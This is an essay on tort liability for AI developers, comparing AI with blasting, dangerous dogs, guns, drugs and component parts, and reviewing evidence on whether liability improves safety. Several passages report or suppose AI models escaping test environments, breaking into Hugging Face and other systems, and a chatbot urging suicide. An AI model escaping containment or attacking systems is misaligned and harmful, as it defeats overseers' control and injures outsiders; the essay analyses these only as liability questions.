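Advocates of strict liability often compare AI to dynamite, partly because a bystander injured by a blast does not have to prove a defect or a careless act. Opponents prefer to compare it to guns, medicines and machine parts, because courts have been more lenient with the makers of those products. Each comparison fits AI in some ways, but they lead to very different liability rules.

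### Blasting and wild animals

In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite and wrecked a garage 125 feet away. New York's highest court ruled for the garage's owner, although he did not try to show that the contractors had been careless. The judges accepted that blasting is lawful and often necessary, but they thought the issue was whether the company that chose to blast or the neighbour who had no part in it should bear the cost.

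Someone who keeps a tiger likewise pays if it bites a visitor, however strong the cage was. Weil's proposal would put frontier models, the most capable that developers have built, under the same rule. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compared AI to blasting after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Debris from a blast sometimes lands where nobody expected, and he thinks a model's safeguards are bound to be imperfect too. *Just Strict Liability* makes a moral argument that covers both dynamite and AI. If people hand a task that calls for human care to something incapable of caring, they wrong anyone it injures, even if they acted reasonably.

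The traditional rule for dogs may suit AI better than the rule for tigers. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knows, or should know, that that particular dog is unusually dangerous. AI models also differ in their tendencies, and developers test for them. A developer that has watched a model try to escape from a test environment is much like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. Like the rule for blasting, the dog rule could cover a developer's internal use of its models.

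Strict liability for blasting and animals falls on whoever is in control at the time. The blaster is liable for the damage, but the company that made the dynamite normally isn't. If a zoo sells a tiger, the buyer is liable for later bites. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers runs the model each time a customer sends a request, so it looks somewhat like a blaster hired by customers. A developer that releases open weights looks more like the dynamite maker.

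Explosives also provide a precedent for stolen model weights. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide the theft. The blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, even though the thieves had caused the explosion on purpose. If a court took the same view of dangerous model weights, people harmed after a theft would not have to prove that the developer's security was poor. But the Alaska court relied on a fixed rule for explosives, and plaintiffs would have to convince a judge that a computer file belongs in the same category.

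### The six factors in section 520

For activities without a fixed rule, most American courts use section 520 of the Second Restatement. It lists six factors for a judge to consider:

1. whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. whether the harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is not a matter of common usage;
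5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Henson (2024) explains in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that an activity need not meet all six factors, but meeting only one is not enough. Most courts start with the third factor, whether reasonable care can make the activity safe, because if it can, negligence law is adequate.

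Henson, a law professor, applies the factors to software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Because less had been spent on Black patients in the past, it passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Henson concludes that the software arguably meets the first three factors, but the evidence on the third, whether care can remove the risk, is mixed. The manufacturer and outside researchers reduced the bias by 84% by changing what the software predicted. Henson treats the remaining bias as a risk that care can't remove, but a judge might take the reduction as proof that care works.

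Releasing a frontier model that can break into computer systems without human help would be a stronger candidate. It fits the first two factors well, since an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people. But both factors concern physical harm, and Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this rule to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss.

On the third factor, the developer would argue that it could have avoided the risk by not releasing the model. The commentary to section 520 partly supports this, because it can be negligent merely to carry on an activity whose value doesn't justify its risk. But under the same commentary, a defendant may carry on an activity that is worth the risk and must still compensate the people it injures.

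The contractors in *Spano* had a good reason to blast, and they still had to pay for the garage they damaged. That is hard to reconcile with Ramakrishnan's view that most of the case for strict liability disappears when there is a strong reason to release a dangerous model. A good reason for releasing a model doesn't by itself show that the victims should bear the cost, so Ramakrishnan still needs his argument about outside benefits.

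The fifth factor, location, means little for software, because a model on the internet can reach everyone, while a quarry can blast far from houses. The same argument about benefits applies to the sixth, and even Henson expects a court to find that the hospital software's value outweighs its dangers.

Henson would drop the fourth and fifth factors for AI and add a new one, whether the harm was unforeseeable even with reasonable care. If a court found that nobody could have foreseen the harm, it could impose strict liability without considering the other factors. This goes too far because, as Henson notes, strict liability usually requires that the defendant knew or should have known that the activity was dangerous. A developer can fairly be said to know that its models will behave in unexpected ways, but so can the maker of almost any machine-learning system, including many that could never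 do serious harm.

### Common usage

Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it is so common that courts do not treat it as abnormally dangerous. Common usage is only one of the six factors in the Second Restatement, but under a later volume of the Third Restatement, on physical and emotional harm, common usage rules out this kind of strict liability.

Advocates can answer that only a few companies train and release frontier models, even though a great many people use chatbots. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats supplying gas and electricity as a common activity, though few companies do it, because the pipes and wires reach most buildings and most people benefit from them. AI models that people use at home and at work look more like the gas supply than like blasting.

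Henson argues that people haven't really accepted the risks of AI, because they often don't know when they are dealing with it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 30% of Americans recognised all six examples of AI in daily life. Henson's argument is strong for software that hospitals use behind the scenes, but weaker for chatbots, which people open deliberately. Even so, the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a chatbot may never have used one.

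A narrower definition of the activity would help advocates more, such as releasing a model that can shut down a power grid, which is not common. Ramakrishnan replies that it may soon become common as more developers in more countries build such models. He is probably right about how courts would apply the rule, but the result would be strange, because victims would lose the protection of strict liability just as the danger spread. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities for a similar reason, which is that a common activity can do more total harm than a rare one.

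### Sellers and users

The other obstacle is that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a chemical company loaded 20,000 gallons of a flammable and toxic liquid into a railway car, which leaked in a yard near Chicago. The railway sued the company for the clean-up cost of almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company strictly liable. He reasoned that the chemical had not corroded the car, so someone had probably been careless in maintaining or inspecting it, and negligence law could deal with that. He added that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity just because its product becomes dangerous when other people handle it.

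A developer that releases a model would rely heavily on that last point. Weil answers that training and releasing the model are themselves the dangerous activity. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he considers a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. A judge would decide which of them had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, and the others would be liable only for negligence. In most states the victim could collect the full amount from any liable company, which could then seek contributions from the rest. Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law.

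### Guns

Guns are the closest comparison for misuse, because a gun that kills a shopkeeper in a robbery has worked as designed. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court rejected strict liability for selling handguns. Ramakrishnan cites the court's reasoning that the danger must be inherent in the activity, not the result of someone's misuse of the product.

The Third Restatement reaches a similar result for a different reason. An activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous only if it would be highly risky even if everyone involved took reasonable care. A robber isn't taking reasonable care, so his crimes don't count towards the danger of selling guns. By the same reasoning, releasing a model that is dangerous only in the hands of criminals would not qualify, but releasing one that breaks into outside systems on its own might.

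In the same year as *Burkett*, one court did allow a gun company to be held strictly liable. Olen Kelley, who worked in a Maryland grocery store, was shot during a robbery. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court rejected his claims that the gun was defective and that selling it was abnormally dangerous. But it created a new rule for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap handguns that are easy to hide and too inaccurate to be much use for sport or self-defence. The court thought their makers and sellers knew, or should have known, that these guns were used mainly for crime. In 1988 the Maryland legislature overturned the rule and set up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell.

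The *Kelley* rule would fit a model that a company had trained to write scams and advertised to fraudsters, but not a general-purpose model, which has many legitimate uses.

Since 2005 a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, has barred most suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. It allows some claims, for example against a dealer who sells a gun to someone he should know is dangerous. Weil attributes the protection to politics, but he also sees a difference between guns and AI, because nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas developers can build safeguards that make a model refuse to help with crimes.

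A second difference is that a developer that keeps the weights still controls its model after release, while a gun manufacturer loses control of a gun when it sells it. Both differences give the developer more responsibility for misuse than a gun manufacturer has. But they also make it easier to say what the developer should have done, so they support a negligence claim at least as well as they support strict liability. The comparison with guns is closest for models released with open weights, where neither difference holds.

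### Prescription drugs

Comment k to section 402A of the Second Restatement makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their intended use. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have very serious side effects but was worth taking because rabies kills. The seller of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives an adequate warning. The comment also mentions experimental drugs that doctors have good reason to use before they know all the risks.

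Courts disagree about how far the exception goes. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court exempted all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design. It feared that companies would otherwise delay or abandon useful drugs, or charge too much for them. Many other courts decide drug by drug whether the exception applies. Under the Third Restatement, a prescription drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients.

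Comment k could help developers argue against strict liability. Weil argues that developers should be strictly liable because nobody knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, but comment k excuses sellers for almost the same reason. Section 520 and comment k both deal with dangers that care can't remove, yet they reach opposite results. The main difference is who faces the danger. A patient takes a drug for her own benefit, after a doctor has weighed the risks, but the owner of the garage in Brooklyn gained nothing from the blast and could not refuse it.

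AI models can put people in either position. An adult who asks a chatbot about his symptoms is something like the patient. Geistfeld, a law professor who works on the American Law Institute's AI liability project, argues that consumers who are adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to be free of risk. On this view, harm caused by an AI model doesn't prove that the model malfunctioned. If a chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, comment k and Geistfeld's argument both favour the developer.

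The comparison with drugs works less well for other harms. Drug companies must test a new drug on patients and get a regulator's approval before selling it, and a doctor then decides who should take it. A teenager can open a companion app without either protection. A warning on the app would not protect a hospital from someone who uses the model to attack its computers. The Third Restatement's test would also be far too generous to developers, because almost any model is useful to somebody.

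### Component parts

A deployer often builds its service on another company's model, much as a shipyard installs another company's valves. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a man who died of a cancer caused by asbestos sued companies that had supplied valves and pumps for his US Navy ship about 20 years before he served on it in the 1960s. The asbestos dust came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from another company's product, under strict liability or negligence. It made exceptions where the manufacturer's own product contributed substantially to the harm, or where the manufacturer took a substantial part in creating the harmful combination of products.

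The US Supreme Court was less generous to manufacturers in a similar case under maritime law, *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). It held that a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product needs a certain part to work, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this.

These rules would protect a developer if a deployer connected its sound model to badly designed hospital software. They would help the developer much less in a case like *Garcia*. Unlike a valve, which does the same simple job on every ship, a model writes nearly everything that a chatbot's users read. If the deployer adds only a name, a personality and a payment page, the model is most of the product. A developer that helps a deployer adapt the model may also fall within the exception in *O'Neil* for companies that played a substantial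 part in combining the products.

### Injuries before a product goes on sale

Medicines and self-driving cars can hurt people during testing, as AI models did in 2026. American law does not generally require a drug company to compensate volunteers injured in a clinical trial. If a trial carries more than minimal risk, federal rules do require researchers to tell volunteers whether they will get treatment or compensation for an injury. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to give up their right to sue for negligence. Germany requires insurance that pays injured volunteers even if no one was at fault.

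In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered organ failure soon after receiving the first doses of an experimental drug, and the small company that had developed it became insolvent within months. Unlike Hugging Face, however, the men had agreed to take part.

Road tests of self-driving cars are therefore a better comparison for models that escape. In December 2017, General Motors was testing a self-driving car in San Francisco, with a backup driver, when it collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. He had not agreed to take part in a test, and nobody had sold the car to the public as a self-driving vehicle. He sued for negligence and the company settled in 2018, so no court decided who was at fault.

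California lets companies test self-driving cars on public roads only if they show they can pay $5 million in damages. This doesn't make them strictly liable, but it makes a victim who wins in court more likely to be paid. A similar rule for AI could require developers to show they can pay damages before they test a model's hacking ability on computers with any connection to the internet. However, negligence law may work better for driving than for AI, because jurors know how a careful driver behaves but few would know how a careful company keeps a model from escaping its test environment.

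### Matching the comparison to the harm

*Catastrophic Liability* describes a disagreement over how closely AI law should follow the law of other dangerous industries. Some writers would apply existing safety controls to AI with only small changes, while others would match each liability rule to the kind of harm it handles best. The second approach is more convincing because no comparison with another industry covers everything a general-purpose model can do.

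| Comparison | Usual American rule | What AI shares | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasting and stored explosives | Strict liability for the company in control | Risk to strangers despite care | Models are widely used, and others may control them after release |
| A dog known to be dangerous | Strict liability for the owner | Tests can reveal a dangerous tendency | A downloaded model has left the developer's control |
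| Guns | Little liability for crimes by users | A working product helps a criminal | Developers can add safeguards and monitor use |
| Prescription drugs | Exceptions to strict liability for design | Great benefits and risks nobody can remove | No prescribing doctor, and strangers can be hurt |
| Component parts | No liability for a sound part | Deployers build on the model | The model may be most of the product |
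| Clinical trials | Usually negligence, unless the sponsor promises to pay | Harm comes before any sale | Volunteers agree to take part |
| Road tests | Usually negligence, with proof of funds in California | Tests can injure outsiders | Careful driving is easier to recognise than careful containment |

When a model malfunctions, the law on dogs is the best guide if the developer already knew of the dangerous tendency, and the drug rules are useful if the mistake is one that a well-informed user would expect. A chatbot that urges a user to kill himself is more like the exploding bottle in *Escola* than a drug with side effects, because no benefit depends on that reply.

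Guns are the best comparison for misuse of a model whose weights are public, and victims have little chance of winning a strict liability claim under gun law. Stored explosives are a better comparison when criminals steal weights that the developer was supposed to guard.

The comparison with blasting gives the best reason to make an AI developer pay for a catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down a city's power, without proof of fault. In both cases the victims are strangers and taking care may not be enough to prevent the harm. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for deciding how much the developer should pay, because a developer might not be able to cover damage to a whole city, while a blasting contractor can usually pay for a wrecked garage. For nuclear power, Congress combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability.

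## Has liability made other industries safer?

Accident records from industries that have faced liability suits for decades give mixed evidence on whether liability makes companies more careful. Liability apparently reduced injuries in some settings and made no measurable difference in others, and accidents involving small planes fell after Congress removed some liability. Most of the research compares more liability with less, and very little compares strict liability with negligence, although the main choice for AI is between those two.

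### Why the effect is hard to isolate

American courts moved from negligence towards strict product liability in the decades after *Greenman*, and many products became safer over the same period. But between 1966 and 1972 Congress also created federal regulators for car safety, workplace safety and consumer products. Engineers improved brakes and machine guards, hospitals got better at saving injured people, and journalists publicised dangerous products. When deaths fall after a change in the law, researchers therefore can't easily tell how much the courts contributed.

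Comparing states removes part of this problem, because federal rules and new technology reach every state at about the same time. But few states have moved from negligence to strict liability while similar states kept the old rule. Manufacturers also sell the same products nationwide, so a single state's law has little effect on their designs. And a state may adopt strict liability because it already has many accidents, in which case strict liability would be associated with more accidents even if it didn't cause them.

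*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) points out that customers who expect compensation have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. This can offset the extra care manufacturers take, so the number of accidents may hardly change even if the law affects how both groups behave.

The best studies use natural experiments, in which a law changes for some people or products but not for similar ones. These approximate the ideal experiment, which would assign liability rules at random.

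### Deaths at work

Workers' compensation is the oldest large American system of liability without fault. An injured employee receives fixed benefits without having to prove that the employer was careless, and in return usually can't sue. Employers buy insurance to cover the benefits. Insurers charge large employers more if their workers have had many accidents, so a dangerous factory costs more to run.

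The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared job death rates in the early 1980s with the benefits that workers in different states could expect from workers' compensation. They estimated that without the system, death rates would have been roughly a fifth to a third higher, which is a large effect by the standards of this research. But every state had workers' compensation, so they had to infer the effect of having none from differences in how generous the benefits were. They also did not compare workers' compensation with negligence suits, which injured workers would presumably bring without it.

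In the 1910s, most states replaced workers' negligence suits with workers' compensation, a form of strict liability. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery accidents fell in states that made the switch, but Price Fishback, an economic historian, found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Factory owners could put guards on machines, but miners worked far apart with little supervision, and those who expected compensation may have taken more risks to dig more coal. These findings are consistent with the idea that strict liability works best when the company that pays also controls the danger.

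### Chemical spills

Hazardous waste provides the closest modern test. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up the worst contaminated sites, whether or not they were negligent. Most states passed their own laws for the remaining sites. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability, and by 1995, 40 did. The others relied on negligence.

*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) counted the chemical spills that companies and others reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1995. Its first result was that states with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than states with negligence rules and similar levels of industry, the reverse of what advocates of strict liability would expect.

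Much of the difference came from small plants. In strict liability states, acid spills increased with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 employees, but not with the number of larger plants. For a state with average numbers of both, Alberini and Austin predicted 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, but this difference could be due to chance. Strict liability states had more plants of both sizes, and using the actual numbers, they predicted 15.6 spills under strict liability and 11.9 under negligence. For industrial solvents, the gap between the two groups of states disappeared after they accounted for which industries each state had.

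Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, examined a question earlier work had left open, whether states with many spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. They counted the people injured in spills. As in the earlier work, a simple comparison made strict liability look harmful, with more than twice as many injuries in states that had it. The gap shrank to about 40% when they accounted for lasting differences between states.

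They then estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its earlier spills and injuries, industries, politics and residents' education. States with worse records were more likely to adopt it. When the researchers used this estimate in place of the actual law, the result reversed, and strict liability appeared to cut injuries by half, although changes from year to year offset part of the reduction. In states that adopted strict liability, injuries fell by about 10% over the next five years. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001), a later version, also found fewer and less severe spills under strict liability, but again only after allowing for the states' choice of law.

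The reversal is plausible, but it depends heavily on the adjustment. The method works only if the facts used to predict a state's law are linked to its injuries solely through that law. Past spills clearly have another link, because the same old plants may still be leaking. Alberini and Austin also could not calculate the usual correction to their margins of error. Since federal law already imposed strict liability for the worst sites in every state, they could measure only what the state laws added.

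Their finding about small plants may be more reliable, because it appeared in both studies. A small company can go bankrupt instead of paying a large claim, so a large company may hand it the riskiest work. In 1973, for example, Allied Chemical moved production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. The EPA later fined the small company $3.8 million for pollution, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid. Such cases may not be typical. Austin and Alberini suggest that small firms in strict liability states specialised in riskier processes, but they note that the law had not necessarily increased the number of small firms.

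The amount at stake also seemed to matter. Among strict liability states, those that could impose punitive damages or make polluters compensate victims had 20% to 26% fewer acid spills, according to Alberini and Austin. The same provisions made no clear difference in negligence states.

### Small planes after 1994

Small planes last for decades, and until 1994 a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever built. That year, the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred product liability claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. About two-thirds of existing planes were already past that limit, and others reached it in the following years.

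The age limit made a useful experiment because manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them when the limit took effect. Any sudden change in accidents was therefore likely to come from the owners and pilots, who had lost the right to sue. Helland and Tabarrok followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. In a typical year, about 0.74% of planes had an accident. After owners lost the right to sue, that figure fell by about 0.08 percentage points, or 11%. At 1993 accident levels, this would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year.

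The result was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the Act had passed. Repeating the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987 showed no effect, which suggests that the result doesn't merely reflect something that happens to planes at that age. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a 15% fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Pilots apparently became more cautious. They flew less at night and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and owners retired old planes sooner. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) reached the same conclusion in the published article. That article put the fall in accidents at 13.6%, as Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). He thought most of the fall came from modest reductions in flying and changes in the kind of flying people did.

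This is strong evidence that users take more care when they can't sue. It does not show that manufacturers would build equally safe planes without liability, because the planes in the study already existed. A company designing a new plane in 1995 still faced 18 years of possible lawsuits. Pilots also have unusual control over the risk, and their own lives are at stake.

Liability can also affect safety through prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability costs for small planes rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old ones, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to home-built planes, which are more dangerous. The estimate assumes that liability caused the fall in sales, but sales of private planes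 also depend on fuel prices, interest rates and the state of the economy. Still, the case shows how a rule that discourages a product can make people less safe if they replace it with something more dangerous.

### Accidental deaths after tort reform

Tort reform is the usual American name for laws that limit lawsuits or the damages plaintiffs can recover. States passed many of them in the mid-1980s, after the price of liability insurance rose sharply. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared rates of accidental death, excluding road accidents, in all the states from 1981 to 2000.

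Rubin and Shepherd found that death rates were about 3.8% lower in states that had passed product liability reforms, such as requiring plaintiffs to prove a defect. Rates were also lower where states had capped damages for pain and suffering, made punitive damages harder to win, or limited the interest on damages. They were higher where defendants could pay less because the victim's own insurance had covered part of the loss. Altogether, Rubin and Shepherd linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that potential victims may have become more careful, but they could not tell which explanation was right.

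The product liability result is fragile. Letting each state's death rate follow its own long-term trend reduced the effect almost to zero. Trying to correct for the reasons states pass reforms made the estimates implausibly large. For example, limiting the interest on damages appeared to cut accidental deaths by more than half. About half the deaths counted were from falls, poisonings and drownings, and in many of those the family would have nobody to sue. Since manufacturers sell nationwide, the comparison between states could also miss a decline in product safety that affected every state alike.

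The estimate in an earlier draft was 14,222 fewer deaths, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). The group, which campaigns against limits on lawsuits, dismissed the research as junk science. That criticism is too harsh, since the published article reports the tests in which its results do not hold. But the total changed by 10,000 between drafts, which makes it a weak basis for policy.

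By contrast, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) estimated that the reforms of the same period led to about 7,500 more road deaths, although product liability reform alone still appeared to reduce them.

No-fault car insurance offers another way to study drivers, because careless drivers have less to fear from a lawsuit where the law makes each driver's own insurer pay. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect. Some researchers found that deaths rose markedly in New Zealand and Quebec, which almost abolished such suits. Others used increasingly sophisticated methods on American data and found no effect.

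### Doctors and hospitals

Malpractice research tests whether the threat of paying damages prevents injuries, though it can't show what strict liability would add, because doctors are liable only for negligence. Many states cap what a jury can award for pain and suffering, which reduces what doctors and hospitals expect to pay when they make a mistake.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. According to Engstrom, their working paper compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and estimated the increase at 10% to 15%. A later estimate was 16%. Jack Needleman, a health policy researcher, called the research behind that estimate the most detailed available (Medical Xpress, 2022). The increase was gradual, and deaths did not visibly rise.

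Engstrom finds the result surprising because malpractice law gives doctors a weak financial incentive to avoid negligence. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, insurance usually pays, and a doctor's premium typically doesn't depend on her own record. The researchers identified injuries from hospital billing records, which miss some injuries, and they acknowledge that another change in health care might explain the increase.

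Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied damage caps and similar reforms using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. They concluded that liability has at most a modest effect on the quality of care. Their disagreement with Zabinski and Black may partly reflect what each pair measured. Zabinski and Black counted a broad range of mostly nonfatal hospital mistakes, while much of the earlier research looked at deaths or at the years immediately after a reform.

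Frakes and Jena (2016) also studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by a national standard. Care appeared to improve where the national standard was higher than local practice. Changing what the law required of doctors therefore seemed to matter more than changing how much they might have to pay, which gives some support to a negligence rule with clear and demanding standards.

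Wider reviews are inconclusive. In 2020, Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice risk and quality of care, 18 of them on tort reform, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022). *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* cites their work as evidence that many studies found no significant link between higher liability risk and better care.

### How lawsuits change what companies do

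Accident statistics rarely show why a company changed its product. To find out, George Eads and Peter Reuter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed people at large manufacturers and published the results in 1983. They concluded that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or pressure from customers did. But companies learned from lawsuits only that they should be careful, not how careful to be, and juries seemed unpredictable. The interviews help show how managers think, but managers may overstate their concern for safety, and Eads and Reuter did not measure whether accidents fell.

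Lawsuits can also uncover defects. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer discovered that General Motors had changed the ignition switch in later Cobalts without changing the part number. The original switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some people at the company had known about problems with the switch for years. The family settled in 2013, and General Motors began recalling cars in February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

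The Melton case is good evidence that a lawsuit can start a recall, but one case can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't favour negligence over strict liability. Melton's parents had to show that something was wrong with the car, so their engineer would have had a reason to examine the switch under either rule.

The Ford Pinto is a more famous but less convincing example. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank burst, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In February 1978 a jury awarded him about $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. According to the popular account, Ford had calculated that compensating burn victims would cost less than making an $11 repair to each car.

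The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in a 1991 article that much of this account is wrong. Ford had prepared the calculation for federal regulators, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers of all American cars, not rear-end collisions. The jury never saw it. The Pinto's overall death rate was about normal for a small car of its time, although it did worse in fires after rear-end collisions. Schwartz accepted the central complaint that Ford knew the tank was vulnerable and decided against inexpensive improvements.

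Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars four months after the verdict. The verdict may have prompted the recall, but Ford was also under other pressure. A magazine had published a widely read exposé in 1977, the federal safety regulator was investigating, and a new federal standard on fuel leaks in rear-end collisions already applied to 1977 models. Nobody can say what Ford would have done without the lawsuit. The threat of liability had also existed when Ford designed the car, and it had not been enough to make Ford protect the tank.

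### Which results could carry over to AI

| Type of evidence | Setting | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability compared with negligence | Workers' compensation in the 1910s | Fewer machinery deaths, more deaths in coal mines | Working conditions and safety laws were changing too |
| Strict liability compared with negligence | State hazardous waste laws, 1987–1995 | More spills in simple comparisons, fewer injuries after adjustment | The benefit depends on the adjustment |
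| Liability of any kind | Workers' compensation in the early 1980s | Job deaths would be a fifth to a third higher without it | No state lacked the system |
| Liability of any kind | Rising liability costs for small planes | Accident rate 25% to 35% higher as planes aged | Sales may have fallen for other reasons |
| Liability of any kind | Interviews with manufacturers | Liability influenced design | No measure of accidents |
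| Removing or limiting liability | Small planes after 1994 | 11% to 14% fewer accidents | Tests the care of pilots, not manufacturers |
| Removing or limiting liability | Tort reform, 1981–2000 | Fewer accidental deaths, but more on the roads | Product liability result disappears with state trends |
| Removing or limiting liability | Caps on malpractice damages | 10% to 16% more preventable injuries in one study, little effect in another | Billing records miss injuries, and insurance protects doctors |
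| Removing or limiting liability | No-fault car insurance | More deaths in some studies, no effect in others | Results vary with place and method |

The hazardous waste studies are the most relevant to AI models that harm outsiders. Like people living near a chemical plant that has a spill, most people whose records are stolen in an AI-assisted attack could do little to prevent the harm. If the adjusted result is right, strict liability helps in such cases, though slowly. But the behaviour of small plants suggests that a rule that made large developers cautious might leave the riskiest services to companies with few assets to lose. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many can adapt one with open weights and offer it to the public.

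The aviation result applies to some users of AI models. A business that couldn't sue over an AI agent's mistakes would have more reason to keep backups and check the agent's work, much as pilots stopped flying at night. The result is a poor guide to how a teenager would use a companion chatbot, because a teenager is unlikely to think about lawsuits, and it doesn't cover people who never used the model.

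Cessna couldn't redesign a plane it had sold in 1970, but a developer can still correct or withdraw an old model that it keeps on its own computers. A law that ended liability after a fixed period would weaken the developer's reason to do either. A model with open weights is more like the old plane, because the developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Strict liability is therefore more likely to improve safety when the developer still controls the model, which is consistent with the contrast between factories and coal mines.

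The evidence on malpractice caps could be relevant to suits over chatbots and suicide, because much of what a bereaved family can claim is for the loss of a person rather than lost income. If Zabinski and Black are right, limiting such damages would make companies less careful, even where insurance softens the effect of liability. But this may not hold for fatal harms, since their study found no visible change in deaths.

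None of these studies can show whether liability prevents catastrophes. To measure its effect, researchers need many accidents before and after a change in the law, and no AI system has yet caused the kind of disaster that worries Weil. Chemical companies and hospitals also learn from frequent smaller accidents and claims, whereas an AI developer might receive no such warning before a model helped someone start an epidemic. For harms of that kind, the case for strict liability still rests on economic theory and on comparisons with activities such as blasting.

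## Has liability driven useful products off the market or slowed innovation?

A company that fears lawsuits can make its product safer or stop selling it. Accident records rarely capture the harm done when a product is withdrawn, because they don't count the illnesses that a missing medicine would have prevented. Childhood vaccines in the 1980s are the best-known American example. As lawsuits multiplied, most manufacturers of one vaccine left the market, and Congress moved injury claims from the ordinary courts to a compensation fund.

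### The whooping cough vaccine

Vaccines protect nearly everyone who receives them but seriously injure a very few. In the early 1970s, a baby named Anita Reyes caught polio shortly after receiving Wyeth's polio vaccine, and the disease left her almost completely paralysed. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict in her favour, holding that Wyeth should have warned her parents and not just the nurse. The court also saw a strong argument for making manufacturers bear such losses as a cost of doing business, even when they were not at fault.

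Engstrom (2015), in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, suggests that this decision encouraged later suits. The 1976 swine flu campaign, in which a vaccine paralysed some recipients, may also have encouraged them, as may a 1982 television documentary about DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The documentary showed convulsing children and claimed that the whooping cough component could do devastating damage. Families filed 24 suits over vaccine injuries in 1980 and 144 in 1985. The president of Lederle, a DTP manufacturer, told Congress in 1984 that plaintiffs were demanding 200 times what the company had earned from DTP sales the year before.

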